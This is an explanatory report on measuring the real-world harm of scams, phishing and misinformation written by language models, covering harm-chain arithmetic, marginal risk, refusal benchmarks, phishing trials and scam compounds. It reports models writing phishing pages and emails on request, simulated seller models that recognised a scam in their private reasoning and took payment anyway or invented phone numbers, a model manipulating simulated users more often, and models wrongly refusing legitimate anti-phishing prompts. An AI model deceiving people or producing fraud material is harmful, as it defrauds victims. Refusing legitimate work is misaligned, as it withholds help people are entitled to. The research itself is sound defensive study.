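# Misinformation and scams written by language models: measuring the harm they cause in practice

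## From a generated message to a loss: the steps to measure

A language model is a computer program that writes text. Developers usually build one in two stages, which Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) explain for non-specialists in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*. First they train a neural network, a statistical model with up to hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, on a very large body of text until it predicts the next word well. Then they fine-tune it by training it further on a small set of examples so that it follows instructions or masters a narrower task. The resulting model can summarise a contract or draft a love letter, and unless something prevents it, it will also draft love letters for scammers.

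Some developers keep the model on their own servers, where they can monitor requests and close accounts. Others publish the model's files, so anyone can download and run it. Developers cannot monitor the use of such an open-weight model, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that they cannot update or withdraw copies already in circulation.

Language models make it very cheap to write a falsehood or a fraudulent email, but how much damage follows is much less clear. Staff who handle abuse on online platforms said in interviews for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) that generative AI has sharply increased the volume and speed of harmful content, including scams. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), systematic data on how common and severe such harms are remain limited, partly because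 embarrassed victims do not report them.

### The vocabulary of fraud and influence

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not the person spreading it believes it. Disinformation is misinformation spread in order to deceive. An influence operation is an organised attempt to shift public opinion while hiding who is behind it. Goldstein and colleagues' definition doesn't require the content to be false, so a network of fake accounts that posts only accurate articles still counts. An operation also doesn't have to persuade anyone. Its organisers may want to stir up people who already agree with them, or to crowd out an awkward story with other content.

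Phishing messages impersonate a trusted sender to obtain clicks, passwords or money. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on phishing text from language models, divides such a message into a pretext (a payment company has suspended your account), a requested action (verify it), some pressure (you have half an hour) and a means of taking the action, usually a link. A language model can write all of this text, but the review treats registering a web domain, getting the email delivered and collecting the stolen passwords as separate operations.

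In spear phishing, the attacker tailors each message to its recipient. In business email compromise, a fraudster posing as a colleague or supplier gets a firm to make a payment. In romance-baiting, the offender builds a friendship or romance over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment, so most of the labour goes into conversation.

### The harm chain

No one loses money because an email exists. Someone has to write it and get it past the filters, a person has to see it, and that person has to act on it before any money moves. The steps from production through delivery, exposure and response to loss make up the harm chain. For fraud, the total is a product:

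> total loss = attempts × share delivered × share exposed × share who respond × average loss

Exposure means that the target sees the message or has the conversation. Each share is a conversion rate, the proportion of people at one step who go on to the next. Invented figures for a gang that sends phishing emails show how the terms interact.

| | Before | Ten times the emails | Ten times the emails, stricter filter | Ten times as convincing, bank stops nine-tenths of the money |
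|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share delivered | 10% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Share exposed | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Share who respond | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Average loss | $500 | $500 | $500 | $50 |
| Total loss | $10,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Sending ten times as many emails earns the gang an extra $90,000 if nothing else changes, but it gains nothing if the mail provider notices the increase and lets through a tenth of the share it did before. In the last column, the gang also gains nothing, because the emails are ten times as convincing but the bank stops most of the money on its way out. Someone who tested only the emails would be right that they are ten times as convincing, but would wrongly report a tenfold increase in danger.

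Because the terms are multiplied together, testing only one can also understate the increase in losses. If a model doubles four of the five terms, losses grow sixteenfold, but a test of any one of those four would show only a doubling.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of product, multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage when it does. Of its nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 increases expected losses most in business email compromise by an amateur with a few days and at most $1,000 to spend, who phishes a way into a small firm's inbox and alters an invoice. The size of that increase deserves little weight, because the estimates came from language models playing the part of security experts and rested on benchmarks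 of hacking skill. The team had no suitable benchmark for deceiving people, and it calls the results illustrative. Writing down every factor is still useful, because people who disagree can see which one they disagree about.

An attack succeeds only if every step does, so they ask for the probability of each step *given* that the attacker has completed the one before. The shares in the harm chain are also conditional, so an assessor cannot safely take them from different sources. A click rate among office workers who opened a test email does not carry over to ten million strangers. The rates may also change together. For example, a gang that uses cheaply generated text to write to ten times as many people will probably reach worse prospects, and its response rate will fall.

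Chen, Wu and colleagues quote three industry figures that measure different steps in different populations, so they cannot be multiplied together to estimate harm. The first is that 82.6% of analysed phishing emails showed signs of AI use. The second is that click rates reached up to 54% for AI-enabled phishing, against roughly 12% for traditional phishing. The third is that reported losses in 2025 from phishing that involved language models came to a little over $10.3 million, compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that Murray and colleagues cite for cybercrime as a whole. A reader could mistake the first two figures for proof of a catastrophe and the third for proof that almost nothing is happening.

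For influence operations, the early steps are the same, but the response is a shift in belief or behaviour, and the loss may not be measurable in money. Exposure matters at least as much. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, draw on the political science idea that voters must receive a message before they can accept it. In their experiments, chatbots persuaded people about as well as campaign advertisements once people were in the conversation. But campaigns can already show advertisements to large numbers of voters, and getting that many to talk to a political chatbot is much harder. Most laboratory studies avoid this difficulty because researchers pay participants for their attention.

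### Capability, realised harm and marginal harm

Arguments about the harm from language models often mix up three quantities. *Capability* is what a model can produce, or achieve with people, under test conditions. *Realised harm* is money lost, beliefs or votes changed, or other damage that has occurred outside a test. *Marginal harm* is realised harm minus the harm that would have occurred if the model had not been available.

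Suppose phishing costs a country $100 million in a year and language models wrote 80% of the messages. If the same gangs would have taken $90 million without the models, using templates and translation software, the marginal harm is $10 million (an attributable fraction of a tenth), not the $80 million that the models' share of messages would suggest.

Even without language models, offenders could reuse templates, hire writers, look up a target with a search engine and run the result through a translation tool. For their invoice scenario, Murray and colleagues cite a man who diverted $470,000 by impersonating a construction company worker, and a California couple who diverted $2.8 million by changing the details on a health insurance invoice. Both cases were reported in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Propagandists could use staff, as when employees of Russia's Internet Research Agency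 posed online as Black Americans and as conservative activists and wrote directly to members of both groups.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of how to make the comparison. It defines marginal risk as the extent to which open-weight models raise the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. The same subtraction works for harm that has already happened, and for closed models. The framework has six steps. The analyst first names the threat, including who the attacker is and what resources they have. The second and third steps are to describe the risk and the defences that exist without the model, such as spam filters, which can stop a bad email whoever wrote it. The fourth is to look for evidence that the model adds to the existing risk. The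 analyst then judges how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps with models of their own, and finally states the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies, one for each type of misuse, against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. Hazell's 2023 study of spear phishing described the threat clearly but gave no evidence that attackers could use open models to get past the protections in email services and operating systems. Musser's 2023 study of disinformation showed that models cut the cost of writing, but it left out the cost of distribution (maintaining fake accounts and evading moderators), which Kapoor and colleagues think is probably higher. Both studies had good evidence about the first step in the harm chain and little about the rest. Kapoor and colleagues say the gaps do not make the studies wrong, but the studies are insufficient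 to show added harm. Using the same framework, they judged the marginal risk of open models low for the automated search for software flaws and considerable for fake sexual images of real people.

The *International AI Safety Report* has since described a high-level consensus that marginal risk is the right measure for open models. However, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools.

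The comparison depends on what "not available" means. If only one model is unavailable, an offender can switch to another, which is known as displacement, so the marginal harm of each model may be close to zero even when their combined harm is large. Comparing each new release only with the previous one also hides cumulative harm. If ten successive models each add 5% to losses, each increase looks tolerable, but losses end up 63% higher. A comparison made on release day can become outdated, since users may later find ways around a model's safeguards or fine-tune them away.

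The right baseline depends on who is asking. A developer deciding whether to publish a model needs to know how much harm it would add beyond that of models already available. A legislator who wants to know how language models as a whole have affected fraud needs to compare them with templates and hired writers. A bank setting its reimbursement budget can ignore the counterfactual and look at realised harm.

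### What people expected

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a family of four language models. It was worried above all about mass-produced disinformation, so it released them from smallest to largest over nine months. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between releases left time to analyse risks and benefits. When OpenAI published the largest version that November, it had evidence on capability. In a survey by its partners at Cornell University, people rated the model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the next size down, and OpenAI counted the small difference in favour of release. The comparison measured only the marginal change from OpenAI's own previous model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had also fine-tuned GPT-2 to write extremist propaganda. OpenAI had much less evidence on realised harm.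 It had found some online discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, but "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It conceded that it could not know of every threat, and it expected misuse to become more likely as such models grew more coherent.

By January 2023, when Goldstein and colleagues published their forecasts, the models were far better. The group, from Georgetown University, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory, drew on an October 2021 workshop of 30 experts. They expected cheaper text to attract more propagandists and to favour firms that sell propaganda. They also expected campaigns to grow, and thought one-to-one chatbots might become a new tactic. Messages would read better to foreign audiences and be harder to trace, because operators would no longer need to paste the same paragraph into hundreds of accounts. The group was highly confident that models would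 be useful for influence operations but said the rest was speculative. One of their open questions was when easy-to-use writing tools would reach the public, which the recent release of ChatGPT had begun to settle.

Most of these forecasts concern who writes, how much and how well. The group said less about whether audiences would change their minds, noting that researchers tend to rely on clicks and shares, which are poor measures of influence. Later that year, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) replied in *Misinformation reloaded?* that such fears were overblown because reaching people had always been the bottleneck.

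### The questions for an assessor

Anyone judging the harm now has to work along the chain, then subtract what would have happened anyway, and only then ask about remedies:

1. What will a model write when someone asks it for a scam or a falsehood?
2. How many people fall for generated scams when researchers test them?
3. Does talking to a model change what people believe, in paid studies and in everyday use?
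4. How much of the malicious text in circulation did a model write?
5. How much money do victims lose, and how much of it reaches the official statistics?
6. Has any influence operation or election falsehood moved opinions or votes?
7. How much of the harm would have occurred without the models?
8. Which measures by developers, detection services, message carriers and banks reduce the harm, and how much of the gain does displacement take back?

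## Testing what a model will write when asked

The cheapest way to study misuse is to send a model a batch of requests for scams or falsehoods and count how many it carries out. Testers don't have to recruit volunteers or trace victims, so a study can cost very little. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) staged 1,200 conversations between a scammer and a buyer, both played by language models, for $18.12 plus at most $15.39 for grading.

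A count of this kind measures how often a model complies. It doesn't measure whether an offender could use the text, or whether the text would work on people, which researchers can learn only by testing it on people. A model may comply at once but produce a fraudulent web page that fails to steal anything, or it may refuse nine requests and write high-quality text for the tenth.

### What counts as a refusal

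A model that can recognise a phishing request may still comply with it. For *GuardPhish*, Mishra, Varshney and Doddipatla (2026) assembled 70,015 prompts about web pages, emails, text messages and phone calls, half of them asking for phishing material and half legitimate. They ran eight open-weight models offline, without a developer's filter. When asked to classify the phishing prompts, the models identified up to 96% correctly. When given the prompts as ordinary requests, they complied up to 98.5% of the time for phone scams. A company that tested only whether its model could identify phishing could therefore wrongly conclude that the model would refuse to write it.

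Each figure is the highest for any model tested, and the two may come from different models. The 96% is also somewhat circular, because five open-weight models from families that the team also tested voted on which prompts counted as phishing. Human experts decided only the 4% of prompts on which the models reached no consensus. The 96% may therefore partly reflect agreement among models rather than skill at recognising phishing.

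The legitimate prompts are included because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect refusal score. During the voting, the five models wrongly flagged between 5% and 26% of legitimate prompts, mostly ones about how to recognise or prevent phishing.

Results for election falsehoods depend heavily on what the tester requests. Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, posed as people sympathetic to election conspiracy theories and pressed six chatbots to agree with them. All six declined every time, according to Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*. But half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, according to an interview with one of the researchers in Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the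 2026 US Midterms*. Claude, for instance, rightly rejected the idea that one bribed election worker could rig an election, but wrongly added that ballots are only counted with party observers present. In a separate test, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), ISD, a research group that studies disinformation, similarly found that no model affirmed misleading election claims more than 4% of the time, though Meta's Muse Spark gave hedged or ambiguous answers to 22% of them and Google's Gemini to 18%.

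This is good news for a voter who asks a chatbot whether voting machines are rigged, but we can't infer much from it about propagandists, who only want material and don't need the chatbot to agree with them. When the Brennan team asked for a hundred instructions for creating fake evidence of election fraud, most chatbots declined. xAI's Grok wrote them all, with a note that some could lead to civil unrest. Every image, video or audio tool the team then tried produced some convincing fakes. One was a government memo about millions of ineligible voters, which is as much text as image.

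The scores also went out of date within months. In October the Brennan Center reran its image requests on six generators, and Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, reported real safety improvements at only one company. ChatGPT had switched to cartoons, which nobody would mistake for photographs. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April. Results could also differ between versions of the same product within a single month. In the first round, the slower version of ChatGPT applied a safeguard that the faster version did not.

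Some replies were hard to score. Ahmed describes tools that produced most of a scene but quietly left out the incriminating part. For example, a tool from the video company Runway replaced mail ballots with ordinary post. A tester who can record only "refused" or "complied" has to choose one of them for that picture.

### Scoring what happens to the money

Squire avoided this problem by recording whether the buyer paid. In the scam, which is common on buy-and-sell sites, the seller offers free furniture, asks for a $70 delivery fee (or half now and half later) and never delivers. Ten models played the seller on plain instructions, with no attempt to defeat their safeguards. Each held 30 conversations with each of four buyers, who ranged from credulous to guarded. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%), usually by the third turn.

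| Seller | Refused, or warned the buyer | Buyer paid in advance | Seller agreed to payment on delivery | Buyer left, or no result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 104 | 2 | 13 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 102 | 10 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 99 | 4 | 4 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 0 | 92 | 1 | 27 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 90 | 29 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0 | 89 | 12 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 78 | 41 | 1 |
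| Muse Spark Open | 55 | 58 | 1 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 25 | 88 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Opus 5.5 refused about as often as GPT-6.1 Sol Pro and much less often than Muse Spark Open. Yet buyers lost money to Opus less than half as often as to Muse, because Opus usually stayed in the role of seller but let the buyer pay on delivery. Grok was the only model to refuse the scam every time, though it rarely refuses to write election material. A model's willingness seems to depend on the kind of request, so its record on fraud is a poor guide to its record on propaganda.

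How serious the 61% figure is depends on what the models understood. The instructions never mentioned that the furniture would not arrive, so some models may have thought the job was honest. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reasoned in one conversation that "I do intend to deliver". But in 133 conversations the seller recognised a possible scam, nearly always in its private reasoning, and took the money anyway. Among conversations where the seller played along, the buyer paid less often when the seller had recognised the scam (48%) than when the seller's readable reasoning showed no sign of recognition (85%).

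The buyers are the weakest part of the test. Three of the four paid in 87% to 92% of the conversations in which the seller complied, but Squire had instructed all of them to want the furniture and to pay once they had certain reassurances. The guarded buyer paid in only 21%. It looked for some sign that the seller was a real person who could be found again, and the most willing sellers invented one. Kimi K3 gave this buyer a phone number 16 times and was paid each time. The simulation did not allow phone calls, but every invented number was in the fictional 555 range, so a human buyer who called before paying would have quickly found that it was fake.

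Models playing victims also make mistakes that people wouldn't. In one conversation, Muse played both seller and buyer. The seller stopped its pitch and warned the buyer not to send money, but the buyer mistook the warning for a prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, and ignored it. The seller then resumed its pitch and the buyer paid. Because each model played against itself, a low payment rate might mean that the seller was honest or only that the buyer was suspicious. Squire does not present the rates as comparable to those of real people.

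Testing a model on simulated people can also change how the model behaves. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with both real and simulated users and found that it used manipulative techniques more often on the simulated ones.

### Output that works and output that looks right

Some products are easy to check because they either work or they don't. In *PHISHGEN*, Ji, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 14 models build imitations of the login pages of Amazon, PayPal, Facebook and the bank Wells Fargo, then ran the pages rather than just reading the code. Of these pages, 96.2% displayed, but only 38.7% of those that displayed could take a password and store it for the attacker. The most common fault was that a page seemed to work but didn't save anything.

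The team ran the same checks on 64 of the ready-made phishing kits that criminals already use, a comparison that this kind of research usually lacks. Of the kits, 57.8% worked, so the average generated page is worse than what an offender could already get. Pages from three of the models did better than the kits, with success rates of 70.9% to 89.7%.

Here too, the models most likely to comply produced lower-quality work. "Uncensored" models, which are open-weight models that people have modified to work without the usual restrictions, were the most likely to produce pages, but their success rate rarely exceeded 45.4%. The success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a commercial model, was between 86.3% and 94.1%.

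The averages probably understate what a patient offender can do, because they include every output, while someone who wants one phishing page can discard the failures. Checking whether a page works takes one trial with a made-up password. If each attempt works 38.7% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five works is 1 − 0.613⁵, or about 91%. Failures surely cluster in the weaker models, so the true figure would be lower for some models and higher for others.

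Appearance is harder to score. Ji and colleagues showed 61 people the imitations next to the real pages and asked how similar they looked, and the average rating was 2.02 out of 5. A poor likeness may still fool someone in a hurry, and phishing victims don't usually have the genuine page open for comparison. The researchers also picked the pages to cover a range of quality, so the average doesn't describe a typical page.

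Ratings like these measure only how convincing something seems to a judge who is asked to assess it. OpenAI's credibility survey for GPT-2 had the same limitation, since readers scored how credible a text seemed, not whether they believed it or acted on it. Many tests now use another language model as the judge, which makes the scores even less direct evidence of how people behave.

### Manipulative wording and changed minds

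Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both a model's wording and its effect on people. Across nine experiments, 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India rated their opinion of a policy, an investment or a health supplement on a scale from 0 to 100. One group then talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which secretly argued for one side and was instructed to use manipulative techniques. A second group talked to the model when it had the same hidden aim but was told not to deceive and was not told to manipulate. A third group read cards that argued for one side. Afterwards everyone rated their opinion again and could act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

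A language model then checked the policy conversations for eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. It flagged at least one in 30.3% of responses when the instructions called for manipulation and in 8.8% when they did not. This more than threefold difference in frequency does not by itself show how much more dangerous the instructions made the model.

The participants' behaviour doesn't support that. On policy, both versions of the model changed more opinions and won more petition signatures than the cards, with no significant difference between the two versions. Neither had a significant effect on donations. In the investment task, both versions got more people to reverse their view and stake their bonus, again without a significant difference, though the manipulative version was better at strengthening views people already leaned towards. Manipulation had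 a clear advantage in reversing opinions only on health, where the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening existing views.

People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely where it disparaged an outside group or cast doubt on their surroundings. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons. The model may have appealed to fear or guilt mainly when someone was already resisting, in which case the appeals didn't cause the failure to persuade. Either way, counting manipulative phrases is a poor way to estimate how many people changed their minds.

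Participants' own impressions matched the model's effect somewhat better. They rated it as less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health than on the other subjects, and health was where it had the least effect. But the cards it was compared with were unusually persuasive on health, perhaps because they were presented as reviews from focus groups, and this would make the model look weaker. Results also varied by country, with significant differences in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries.

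### From a test score to a loss

Even if real buyers behaved like the simulated ones, Squire's 61% success rate for AI scams would not measure added harm, because the experiment had no human scammer for comparison. The credulous buyer needed only the name of an account to pay into, so a canned reply would probably have worked just as well.

The test also left out the hard parts of running a scam. As Squire points out, a working scam needs a real listing, an account that survives moderation and a way to move the money. Ji and colleagues likewise left out hosting, domain registration and avoiding takedown. In a hypothetical case, a gang posts 1,000 listings and moderators remove 950 before anyone replies. If each of the remaining 50 attracts one buyer, a 61% success rate brings in about 30 payments. If human scammers with a script would have got 25 from the same buyers, the model has added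 about five.

A test of success per conversation can also understate the harm, because it cannot detect harm that comes from a larger number of conversations. A scammer would pay only for the seller's side of the conversation, which cost less than half a cent per payment for four of the ten models, so a gang short of staff could answer far more buyers than before. Some studies, such as the one in which Reuters sent chatbot-written phishing emails to older volunteers, at least use real people instead of simulated victims.

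## Measuring whether generated scams work on people

To learn whether people fall for generated scams, researchers have to send them some. In a phishing trial, they prepare several kinds of email, randomly assign them to recipients, and count the clicks. Each recipient gets a unique link, so a web server can match every click to the kind of email that contained it. The link leads to a harmless page, which usually explains that the email was a test.

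### How a phishing trial works

Random assignment matters because some people are far more likely to click than others. If new students got the model's emails and computer security staff got the human-written ones, a difference in clicks would mostly reflect who received them.

How to interpret a trial's result depends on the email used for comparison. A generic email from a spam folder represents what careless criminals already send, while one an expert wrote for a particular person represents what a skilled criminal could do and is much harder to beat. Without any comparison, a trial can measure how often people click, but not how many of those clicks are due to the model.

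Asking for consent can distort the results, because people who have just agreed to receive phishing emails will be looking out for them. Some researchers, with approval from an ethics board, recruit volunteers with a vague description of the study and tell them the truth afterwards (debriefing). Others attach their trial to a security exercise that an employer had already planned. This reaches thousands of people who would not have volunteered, but the employer may insist on warning them first.

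Most trials record whether people click but not what happens afterward, and some studies only ask for opinions. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated emails that a model had written from social media data as more realistic than real phishing samples (an average of 4.17 against 3.77) and less suspicious. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, showed 180 American workers about eight emails each and asked what they would do. The workers chose to open the link 36.9% of the time, even though the consent form had told them the emails were simulated phishing. Differences between emails within the same survey are more useful than that figure, which can't predict how often people would click in a real office.

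### Personalised emails at a German university

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on personalisation. The researchers targeted 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig during the university's regular phishing exercise.

Starting with only email addresses, a program searched the web for each one and downloaded the first five results. Small open-weight models then picked out the passages about each address's owner, wrote a profile, chose a plausible sender (such as a conference organiser) and composed an email. The search found public information on 4,010 people. Processing them took about 50 hours on one graphics card and cost roughly $120, or $0.03 per email.

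Of these people, 3,310 were due to get the model's personalised email. Another 100, chosen at random, got emails from a senior phishing researcher, who spent five minutes reading about each person and two minutes writing. Everyone else, including all those without public information, got a generic email, either a password-reset notice adapted from the university's earlier exercises or a survey invitation that GPT-4o had written.

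The university warned all employees a week before the first emails went out and sent them training material. Employees could not opt out. The staff council had approved the exercise on condition that nobody could trace a click to an individual, which also meant that the researchers couldn't remove someone's data on request.

People clicked on 3.9% of the generic emails, 10.0% of those personalised by the models and 24.2% of those personalised by the human. Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalising emails with a model almost triples the click rate.

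That overstates the effect. Most of the generic emails went to people about whom the search had found nothing, and those people clicked less, perhaps because more of their accounts were dormant. The researchers had anticipated this problem and also sent generic emails to 600 randomly chosen people with public information. The difference is smaller when the comparison includes only people with public information and only delivered emails.

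| Public information about the recipient | Clicks on emails personalised by a model | Clicks on generic emails |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 136 of 1,073 (12.7%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |
| Medium | 128 of 1,062 (12.1%) | 12 of 181 (6.6%) |
| Much | 66 of 1,042 (6.3%) | 10 of 183 (5.5%) |
| All with public information | 330 of 3,177 (10.4%) | 32 of 547 (5.9%) |
| None found | not sent | 112 of 3,106 (3.6%) |

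Personalisation raised clicks by a factor of about 1.8, not 2.7. Because the generic emails drew only 32 clicks in this group, the true factor could plausibly be between 1.25 and 2.5. Personalisation still had a real effect, and it costs little.

### Why personalisation helped and fluent writing didn't

The two generic emails did about equally well, with 3.7% of recipients clicking on the one GPT-4o wrote and 4.1% on the one a human wrote. A criminal can write or copy one generic email and send it to thousands of people, so a model that writes fluently saves very little work. A personalised campaign takes more labour because it needs a new text for every recipient.

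The comparison is imperfect because a survey invitation and a password reset are different lures. GPT-4o may have written a better email around a weaker pretext, and staff may have recognised the password reset from earlier exercises. But an older trial supports the same conclusion. In *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), researchers sent phishing emails to about 9,000 employees of a large public university. When the sender appeared to be the recipient's supervisor, emails written by a model did about as well as those written by people.

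Francia and colleagues' survey tested the effect of personal details, using emails that GPT-4o wrote at four levels of detail. The first level included only the name of the person's workplace, the second added their name and job title, the third their responsibilities, and the fourth a colleague and a shared project. The share of responses that chose to open the link rose from 31.9% at the lowest level to 43.0% at the highest. Participants said they trusted messages that matched their routine, while wrong details reduced their trust. One participant replied "I don't do lesson plans" to an email that told them to bring theirs.

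This may be why more public information didn't help the attacker in Braunschweig, where people with the most public information clicked on 6.3% of the personalised emails, barely more than their rate for generic ones. Francia's participants had typed in their own details, so the extra facts were true and current, whereas a web search for a professor with a long public record returns old projects, other people's biographies and committee minutes, and a small model has to choose among them.

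Czybik and colleagues attribute the lower click rate among people with much information to the models, which they say paraphrased long profiles until the personal details were lost. Their measurements support this only weakly. The typical email kept 17% of the words in the profile for these people and 18% for everyone else, a very small difference compared with the halving of the click rate. People with long public records may also be used to unsolicited conference invitations, though they weren't noticeably more careful in general, since they clicked on generic emails about as often as the others did.

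The human's emails still had more than twice the click rate of the models' emails. With 24 clicks from 99 delivered emails, the human's true rate could be anywhere from 17% to 34%, but even the bottom of that range is well above 10%. But the 100 emails took the human 11 hours and 40 minutes, and at that pace, writing to the other 3,310 people would have taken about 386 hours.

The model was much cheaper per click, at about 30 cents. The human's time cost about $1.09 per click at $2.25 an hour, roughly the average wage worldwide, and nearly $17 at average American wages. The model is a clear improvement for a criminal who now sends generic emails to everybody, but one who wants to get into a particular firm, and has a few hundred names to work with, might still do better to write by hand.

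### A higher click rate from 101 volunteers

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) got a much more alarming result in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*. They recruited 101 students and other people connected with universities, offering a $5 gift card or donation. The volunteers signed up for what was described on the sign-up form as targeted marketing emails, and learned about the phishing and click tracking only afterwards.

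The researchers randomly assigned the volunteers to four groups of about 25. One group got a generic email adapted from real spam, and 12% clicked. A second got an email from human experts, and 54% clicked. For the third, an automated tool used GPT-4o to research each person on the web and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the email, at a cost of about four cents. In this group, 54% also clicked. The fourth group got emails from the same tool after people had checked and sometimes edited them, and 56% clicked.

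Chen, Wu and colleagues also quote 54% for AI-enabled phishing and 12% for traditional phishing as industry statistics. These figures almost certainly come from this trial, where they represent 14 people and 3 people.

That gap is too large to attribute to chance. The tie between the model and the experts is much less certain, because in groups this small the true rates could differ by more than 25 percentage points in either direction. The tie also depends on the experts' choice to send their whole group one email about a cross-disciplinary research project, which suited academics in general but wasn't tailored to any individual. In 11 of the 24 copies, a formatting mistake extended the link over the remaining 25 words of the email, so that it ran across several lines. Eight of those 11 people clicked, compared with 5 of the 13 who got the email as intended. The difference may be chance,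 but it makes the experts' 54% less reliable.

So this trial doesn't really contradict the one in Braunschweig, where the human wrote to each person separately and the models were small enough to share a graphics card. Neither team compared a leading model with an expert who tailored every email. The models are also out of date, so both trials probably underestimate what an attacker could do today. When Heiding and colleagues reviewed their tool's emails from 2024, they would have left 71% unchanged, up from 25% in their 2023 study.

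The recipients' expectations probably explain much of the gap between 54% and 10%. Heiding's volunteers had signed up for targeted emails and told the researchers where they worked or studied and in what field. The employees in Braunschweig had just read a warning about phishing.

### The Reuters test on older people

Reuters reported in September 2025 on a trial with 108 older volunteers, recruited through a large seniors' community and a computer club in California. Journalists had asked chatbots for several dozen phishing emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to work, including one that advertised an invented charity called the Silver Hearts Foundation. Fred Heiding then sent each volunteer one to three of the nine emails, and about 11% of the volunteers clicked.

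The academic account, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025), gives the numbers behind that percentage. The 108 participants received 268 emails between them and 12 people clicked, so 11% of people clicked but the click rate per email was 4.5%. For comparison, Reuters mentions that 5.8% of the test emails that clients of the security firm Proofpoint sent to their own staff succeeded. The chatbots did slightly worse per email than these ordinary phishing tests, although comparing 11% with 5.8% would suggest they did twice as well.

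Even the corrected comparison shows little, because office workers and retired Californians differ in many ways. The trial also had no control arm in which volunteers received old-fashioned scam emails or genuine offers from a local charity, so the 12 clicks might all have happened without the chatbots' writing.

Choosing the most convincing emails should have raised the rate, though a criminal would choose them too. But sending several emails within a few days to people who knew they were in a study of emails should have lowered it.

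The trial shows that emails from commercial chatbots can get older people to click, despite the chatbots' safeguards. Eight of the 12 successful emails came from Meta AI and none came from ChatGPT or DeepSeek, but these counts can't be used to rank the chatbots, because the emails used different stories and some chatbots supplied far more of them than others. Reuters warns against reading the results as a comparison.

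### Inside the scam compounds

Romance-baiting scams depend on weeks of conversation, so a click rate is a poor measure of whether they work. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) starts with interviews, conducted between 2022 and 2025, with 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Most were low-level scammers, mainly survivors of human trafficking, and 30 held more senior or specialised roles such as compound manager, money launderer or AI specialist. The researchers also spoke to five victims. They interviewed only people who were physically safe, so workers still trapped in the compounds are probably under-represented.

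According to the insiders, low-level workers send the first messages, often pretending to have contacted the wrong number, and drop anyone who seems poor or suspicious. Once they have won a victim's trust, they pass the conversation to a senior colleague, who handles the fake investment. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff did the chatting. Gressel and colleagues apply that share to scam labour in general, but they measured it only in this division.

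The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 people they interviewed from then on said ChatGPT was part of daily operations. Workers used it to polish drafts, translate messages and suggest replies. Three former forced labourers gave Reuters a similar account. Some compounds were experimenting with letting one worker hold several conversations at once, but nobody reported a scam that ran without people. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to a model.

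The interviews offer some evidence about marginal harm. The researchers found models in use almost everywhere they looked, but mostly to assist people who would have been sending the messages anyway. Better translation may let a scam compound reach victims in more countries, but we can't tell from the interviews how much more money it takes as a result.

### A week of conversation with a machine

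To find out whether a model could do the chatting alone, Gressel and colleagues recruited volunteers from a university community for a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer was to message two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The volunteers thought both partners were people, but one was a program running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

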